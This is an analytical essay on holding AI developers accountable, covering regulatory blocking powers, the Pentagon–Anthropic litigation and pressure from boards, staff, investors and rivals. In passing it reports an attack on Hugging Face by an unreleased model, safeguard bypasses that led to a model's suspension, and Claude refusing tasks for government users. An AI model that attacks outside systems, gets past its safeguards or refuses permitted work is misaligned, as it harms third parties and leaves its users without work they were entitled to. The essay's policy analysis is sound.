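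The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and pilots had new training requirements. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion. So a government can stop sales of a leading exporter's most important product, but the exporter's home regulator may be among the last to act. If a frontier model caused a disaster, European officials might also act before American ones.

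The FAA can also impose lighter restrictions. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month, which put pressure on the company while airlines kept flying most of their planes. A regulator could similarly limit who may use an AI model, as Lutnick did when he let about 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5.

Aircraft are easier to judge than AI models, because engineers largely agree on what makes an aircraft fit to fly and investigators can recover flight recorders from a crash. AI developers and governments do not yet agree on when a model is safe enough to release.

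Clayton has compared AI with aviation, saying that the United States had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". But the FAA originally had a legal duty to promote the industry as well as to regulate it, and critics thought this made it too lenient. After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote. The Super Intelligence Force has both of the tasks the FAA had before that change, promoting an industry and regulating it.

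### Proposals for a power to block

Shortly before the June letter, Amodei published an essay calling for a law letting the government "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 30 November, he and Altman separately renewed their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models (Grande, 2026).

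The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only if the government discloses the decision and the developer can challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. These safeguards would address many of the complaints about the Fable letter. They could also slow the government down, so a law might allow an emergency order that expires after a few weeks unless a judge extends it.

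Several bills would move in this direction:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would forbid the release of an advanced model whose developer had not taken part in federal testing. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.
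- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both from 2026, are early attempts at some of the reforms that the Center for American Progress wants.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a lighter system. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before selling them in a country and disclose in confidence how they built and tested them, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could stop most sales by suspending a model's registration. This would also work against foreign developers, because their customers in the country would have to obey its laws. Tino Cuéllar, one of the scholars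 who first made the proposal with Hadfield, is joining Anthropic as its head of global affairs.

A regulatory power that applies only at release would not cover some of the most serious incidents of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released. Just Security's proposal has this gap because its regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model widely available, not during training and testing. Customers also could not help enforce a ban on internal use, because a model used only inside the company has no customers.

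Blocking internal use would need a different trigger from blocking a release, which has a date, because a company may expand its own use of a model gradually, without any single decision that a regulator could review. The law could instead require approval before a developer gives a highly capable model access to the internet or lets it run experiments without supervision. Regulators would need regular reports or inspectors inside the company to know when approval was required. Such a rule would also interrupt ordinary research far more often than a review of finished products, so legislators would have to set the capability threshold high.

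The main economic objection to a blocking power is that it would protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose a review costs $20 million and delays a release by a month. A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue can easily pay and keep selling its older models while it waits. A start-up with $200 million in the bank and no other product spends a tenth of its money and earns nothing that month. RUSI adds that a close relationship with government reviewers can also help a company win public contracts.

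Legislators could exempt less capable models and have the government pay for the tests. That would spare most small firms, but a challenger would still face the full review just as its model became good enough to compete. A strict deadline for the review would help the challenger most, because an established company can wait longer.

Large companies may also write the standards. Since the Fable dispute, Anthropic has been drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, and a published scale might have prevented the suspension. But a scale written partly by four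 of the industry's largest companies may best suit their own products and safeguards, so a regulator should test it on other developers' models before using it to decide which models to block.

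## Whether the Pentagon held Anthropic accountable or coerced it

Governments sometimes use their power over AI developers for purposes other than making models safer. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Officials said they were defending an elected government's authority over its armed forces, while Anthropic said they were punishing it for disagreeing.

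### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

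In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

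By February both sides were arguing in the press. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

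The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying they were "very close". They did not reach agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

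### The argument over who decides

The Pentagon's case starts from the fact that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that writes the laws those forces must obey. If Anthropic can forbid uses that the law allows, a private company and its unelected chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide part of what the military may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

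Commanders also need to know in advance what a system will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a model the military depends on.

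Anthropic replied that it had never asked to approve operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. On his account, Anthropic was offering a product with stated limits, and the Pentagon could take it or buy from someone else. Hegseth had said he had many other vendors to choose from. A company that is free to refuse to sell to the military should also be free to sell it a model for only some purposes, and to explain why in public. If the government can punish it for explaining, the people who know most about a model's weaknesses will have a reason to keep quiet about them.

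Anthropic could also question how much protection the word "lawful" provides, since the government's own lawyers often interpret the law first, as they did over Libya in 2011, and voters may never learn of a secret surveillance programme.

The government is right that elected officials should decide how the country uses force, but this does not oblige any particular company to supply the military. The two principles conflict only if the military cannot manage without Claude, because Anthropic's terms would then limit what the military can do in practice. The Defense Production Act is meant for cases in which the government needs a company's products for national defence, but Hegseth instead chose a statute for excluding dangerous suppliers.

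### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, which define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges to an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the February announcements in a federal trial court in California.

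| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September |

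Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and written them into a contract. The Pentagon's only analysis of the risk was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government did not dispute this in court. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

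In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. The majority cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", MeriTalk reported.

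A model trained to refuse a task may still refuse it after the military has installed it, so this fear does not depend on a back door. But the two courts saw the facts differently. Katsas thought Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, while Lin found that the two military restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. She also examined refusals in 2025 at the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

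Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, so it should cover only similar hostile or deceptive conduct. In her view, Congress was targeting foreign adversaries who tamper with government systems, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

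The majority's reading of "any person" is more convincing, since Congress could have written "adversary" again and did not. But its reading of "manipulate" leaves few suppliers outside the law, and it could cover companies that few people would call a threat to national security. The National Law Review gives two examples, a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay and one that can send out updates.

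The split does not follow party lines exactly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, are Trump appointees. President Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson, like Katsas and Rao, is a Republican appointee.

### Speech and due process

The difference in wording can explain why the courts disagreed about the statutes. It cannot explain why they disagreed about the Constitution.

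To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Judge Lin's order quotes Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's statement that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it.

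The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Amodei had campaigned for years for limits on AI without retaliation, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating even after he published articles on the subject. On this view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The timing partly supports each court. Hegseth set his ultimatum two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract, so a private refusal might also have led to a designation. But Amodei had already discussed the issue in a January essay and a February newspaper interview, and Michael explicitly counts Anthropic's publicity against it in his memo. Lin was also reviewing more government actions than the D.C. Circuit was, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. A refusal to sign might explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude,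 but it is a poor explanation for telling a military supplier it could not use Claude in civilian work.

On due process, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before imposing the penalty. Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how its technology works. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to reply afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. But the Pentagon had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Michael was still negotiating after the designation. The Pentagon could probably have given Anthropic a few days to answer a four-page memo.

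Both statutes also require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found only boilerplate on this point. Hegseth had sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none discussed an alternative. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to checking Claude's uses system by system. It also doubted that the label did more damage than an ordinary cancellation for the same reasons would have, and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

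The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided on the request by mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. The government was expected to fight Lin's ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Until a court changes either ruling, the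 Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider measures.

### Applying the four conditions

Neither court had to decide whether the government was holding Anthropic accountable. Legality alone does not settle that question, because a lawful measure can still be coercive, and the war over Kosovo suggested that breaking the law may be defensible.

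The first condition is a recognised standard, and it is the hardest for the government to meet. Anthropic broke no law by refusing a new contract term, and Hegseth's January rule governed what his own officials put in contracts but did not oblige any company to sign them. The idea that suppliers must allow every lawful military use is not widely accepted either. Former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit. The supply chain laws do contain a standard, but under the majority's reading of § 4713, a supplier can be excluded without having done anything wrong. Such an exclusion is more like the recall of a dangerous product than a judgement on the maker's conduct.

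The Pentagon had plenty of information about Anthropic's position, including months of emails, but it knew much less about the supposed danger. Hegseth announced his decision before Michael had written down the reasons for it, and those reasons included a technical claim that the government later stopped defending. Anthropic was able to respond only after the decision, and its response did not change the outcome.

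Nobody disputes that the government was able to sanction Anthropic, but whether it had the right to do so depends on the measure.

**Declining to buy.** Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help it leave. A buyer who threatens to go elsewhere unless the seller accepts its terms is bargaining, and Anthropic had no right to a new contract. If the Pentagon had simply let the agreement end, that would have been neither accountability nor coercion in any troubling sense. Trump's order is harder to classify because it stopped purchases by agencies with no part in the dispute, such as the federal housing finance regulator. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, the only one of its five claims that the company lost outright. But she found that the order was retaliation, so even a refusal to buy can be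 a punishment if its purpose is to silence a critic.

**Excluding Anthropic from defence work** is lawful for now under § 4713, and the government had a serious reason to want suppliers whose models do what commanders expect. However, Hegseth had offered not to designate Anthropic if it signed. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that was the danger, signing would not have removed it, and the offer made little sense as a precaution. Officials could reply that signing would have shown that Anthropic could be trusted. But that would make agreement with the secretary the test of whether a supplier is safe, which is what Henderson objected to. The exclusion may have been partly a precaution, but Hegseth used the threat of it to coerce the company.

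**Ordering others to cut ties.** Hegseth's ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors was plainly coercion. It applied even to work unrelated to the military, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally, but he had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled six months later.

### What the state's leverage was for

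The Pentagon contract gave the government little leverage over Anthropic because it was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue. Anthropic estimated that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its corporate customers also work for the government. A state can therefore put much more pressure on a developer by deterring its other customers than by cancelling its own orders.

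Anthropic did not give in by the deadline. It could withstand the consequences because its business was growing fast and because Lin suspended the measures within a month. A smaller company that earned half its revenue from defence contractors might have had to sign. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so the episode may have influenced suppliers that never had a dispute with the Pentagon.

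The government's need for Anthropic's models also weakened its threats. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

Fines, liability and release bans are mostly meant to make developers take more care. Here, officials used state power to try to remove a restriction that a developer had placed on its own model. Four months later the same administration suspended Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards were too weak. The two actions are consistent if the aim is for the government, not the company, to decide what a model may do. But they show that giving the government more power over developers will not necessarily make AI safer, since that depends on what the officials who hold that power want. Michael, whose memo supported the designation,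 is now building the government's incident-reporting system for developers.

Congress could settle much of the original dispute by deciding whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If it banned these uses, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them, and Anthropic could sign. If it expressly allowed them, the Pentagon could point to a decision by elected legislators, although Anthropic would still be free not to sell.

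## Pressure from boards, staff, investors, customers and rivals

A developer also depends on people outside government. Employees build its models, investors pay for its computers, customers buy its products, and its directors can dismiss the chief executive. Each group can penalise the company, sometimes faster than a court could. But many of these people gain when the company moves quickly, so their pressure does not always favour caution.

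### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. When people leave, the organisation loses customers or workers, but its managers do not learn from this what went wrong. People who use voice can explain the problem, but managers can ignore complaints unless the people complaining might leave or have some power over them. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

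Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman concluded that competition from lorries helped keep Nigeria's railways bad. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of complaining, and the railways could fall back on public money when they lost revenue. Similarly, an AI developer may become less careful if its most cautious researchers resign.

| Group | Exit | Voice | What it usually wants |
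|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Resigning | Questioning or dismissing executives | A successful company and, in some firms, a public mission |
| Staff | Resigning, often to join a competitor | Internal objections and open letters | Pay, interesting work and an employer they can defend |
| Investors | Selling shares | Votes and meetings with managers | Returns |
| Customers | Cancelling | Complaints and contract terms | Useful, reliable and cheap models |
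| Rivals | Leaving a joint commitment | Public criticism and shared standards | Market share, and rules that suit them |

### Charters and boards

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must run it for the benefit of its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

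Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must own 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November 2026, about 18,800 shares would have been enough. But a court will accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it. The law therefore mostly protects cautious directors from shareholders who want more profit, and does little to make careless directors cautious. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI had done by May 2024.

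Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. It cannot directly dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects could. The co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

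In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trustees look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk. But because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt the company from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

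OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities. They obtained several undertakings:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
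- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or stop a release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These commitments come closer to meeting the four conditions for accountability than an ordinary corporate charter does, because public officials can hold OpenAI to them. Their weak point is that nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board.

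Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the committee uses its power. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* notes that the committee's decisions are not public, and that OpenAI added mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, some from former employees.

The article, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, offers the board as a partial model. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts, and its rulings on individual cases bind the company. For example, it made Meta restore a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. But Meta can reject the board's broader recommendations and is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. Restoring a video also costs Meta almost nothing, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to withdraw a model that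 earns billions.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members had decided he was "not consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to remove him and no duty to investors, because OpenAI's founders had designed the board to put OpenAI's mission first.

Sam Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of the board firing him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Investors also pressed for his return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

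OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant they would lose little by leaving, so their threat to quit was credible. Without its staff, OpenAI would have been worth very little to the charity, regardless of its charter.

The directors also hurt their own case by explaining so little. Employees could not judge whether Altman had done anything that deserved dismissal. Many of them expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so it is unclear how much they were defending a leader they trusted and how much they were protecting their money. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information and that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

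A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The episode shows that staff and investors could overrule a board decision about safety, but not that they did so in this case.

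OpenAI's employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's share structure gives its employees a version of that power without a walkout, because they can join the founders in a vote against the trust. The trust is therefore least likely to prevail when founders and staff agree to take a risk that outsiders would reject.

### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Employees have sometimes made a company more cautious. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that rule, which the employees had no way to enforce once their protest was over.

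OpenAI lost several critics in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its team on controlling future systems, resigned in May, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic, and OpenAI disbanded the team. His exit gave OpenAI bad publicity and strengthened a competitor, but it also left OpenAI with one fewer senior person arguing for safety.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, asked in a letter for the right to warn the public about risks. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate. California's SB 53 later gave some employees part of what the letter asked for.

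Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing Anthropic's alignment methods, stayed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He can still object when Anthropic makes decisions. Coxon can speak more freely, but his influence now depends on whether journalists, politicians and former colleagues pay attention.

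Staff had already called for a slower pace in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei wrote in a similarly titled essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had advanced so fast since about the summer. The staff may have influenced him, or both may have reacted to the same events.

A chief executive can also use recruitment to pressure competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In Hirschman's terms, he is adding voice to exit, since the recruits also explain why they went elsewhere.

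Amodei is describing his own experience and has an interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly to seem a good fit. The other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Developers pay staff partly in shares, which can discourage employees from pressing a company to slow down, because they may lose money if it falls behind. The researchers who are hardest to replace have the most power to object, but they also tend to own the most shares.

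### Why investors may reward speed

Shareholders can change a company's direction if they have enough votes. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the board because large funds supported its criticism of the company's climate strategy. A similar campaign would fail at Anthropic, because the co-founders can outvote all the public investors together and the trust chooses most of the directors.

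These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from investors who want faster releases, but also from those who want more caution. KSL reports that after most of the founders have left, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third facing election at a time. Investors will then need longer to replace the board.

Large funds have one reason to care about harm to outsiders. Suppose a release earns a developer $100 million and does $300 million of damage to other companies. A fund that owns 5 per cent of all of them gains $5 million from the developer but loses $15 million on its other shares, so it should prefer that the developer not go ahead with the release. But the fund has no such reason if the damage falls on people whose losses do not affect share prices.

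Most investors hope to profit from growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity add to this pressure. It must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it is training a new model, so delay postpones revenue without saving much money.

A stock market listing forces a company to disclose risks, and executives can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its filing that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to competitors without recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, so he reads this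 as the core of its business plan.

A month later Amodei called for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if he thinks Anthropic must keep up while competitors are free to continue. But investors have bought shares in a plan that the chief executive wants Congress to restrict.

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced a delay in training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which obliged many funds to buy them. The rise therefore does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

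The delay was also small for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. If the new model brought in an extra $1 billion a month, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion in revenue, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the company's value. Ordinary daily movements in the share price would hide a fall of that size.

### What customers can change

In a 2008 article, the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention and when their reputation had already been falling. Boycotters can therefore succeed without reducing sales much, because managers also fear bad publicity. The finding also suggests that an unreported boycott will achieve little.

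Some campaigns have brought measurable benefits. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), by the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, examined factories in Indonesia, where campaigners had criticised conditions at suppliers to Nike, Adidas and Reebok. They compared wage growth before and after the campaigns at foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted industries and districts with that elsewhere. Real wages rose much more at the targeted factories. Their profits and investment fell, and small factories became more likely to close, but overall employment did not fall significantly.

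Nike's critics had advantages that critics of AI developers often lack. They could compare wages across factories, and Nike depended on shoppers who could easily switch to another brand. A developer's customers usually cannot tell how carefully it tested a model. Many are businesses that have built software around one company's models and would have to pay to change that software if they switched.

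The nearest thing to a mass boycott of an AI developer came in early 2026. On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military's classified systems. Campaigners urged people to abandon ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, an app-tracking firm, estimated that Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent the next day. Anthropic's Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps. Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording against domestic surveillance to the agreement.

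The uninstall figure shows that many more people than usual deleted an app on one day, but not how many cancelled a subscription or came back a month later. OpenAI's own employees were also objecting, so customer pressure may not have been the only reason the company changed the wording of its terms. But the company made the change in much less time than the Pentagon dispute took to reach a court.

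Customers are more likely to act over a grievance that is easy to explain, such as surveillance or killer robots, than over one that is harder to explain, such as a missing risk assessment. They also have more reason to punish a fault that affects them than one that endangers strangers. For example, a bank may drop a model that leaks its data but keep using one whose developer lets experimental agents attack other companies.

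### Rivals and the cost of pausing alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only its own work. A simple game shows how this can keep two developers moving faster than either wants. Each number is the value of an outcome to one developer, and the other developer faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 | −2 |
| **Developer continues** | 5 | 1 |

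Both would rather pause together, which is worth 3 to each, than continue together, which is worth 1. But both continue, because that is better for each, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, continuing is worth 5 rather than 3, and if the other continues, it is worth 1 rather than −2.

Pressure from staff or customers can lead developers to pause if it reduces their payoff from continuing by enough. A reduction of more than 2 makes pausing worthwhile if the rival also pauses, and a reduction of more than 3 makes it worthwhile even if the rival continues. Between 2 and 3, pressure works only if each developer believes the other will pause, so a company needs some way to check what its rivals are doing.

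Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its best-known safety promise. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum. Just Security reports that its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". No outsider could stop the change, because Anthropic had made the promise to the public and not in a contract. SB 53 also lets developers revise their safety frameworks, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons within 30 days.

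The old promise may still have done some good. OpenAI and Google published comparable policies after Anthropic's, which fits Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be responsible. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standard is far too low, so getting others to meet it is not worth the extra speed.

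### Scorecards and voluntary promises

Outsiders can publicly compare developers, which may embarrass the worst performers. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks experts to grade companies on safety. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic ranked first among seven developers with a C+, and no company received better than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable systems. A bad grade carries no direct penalty, but the grades give recruits, journalists and legislators a quick way to compare companies. Companies with little reputation for safety have less to lose from a bad grade.

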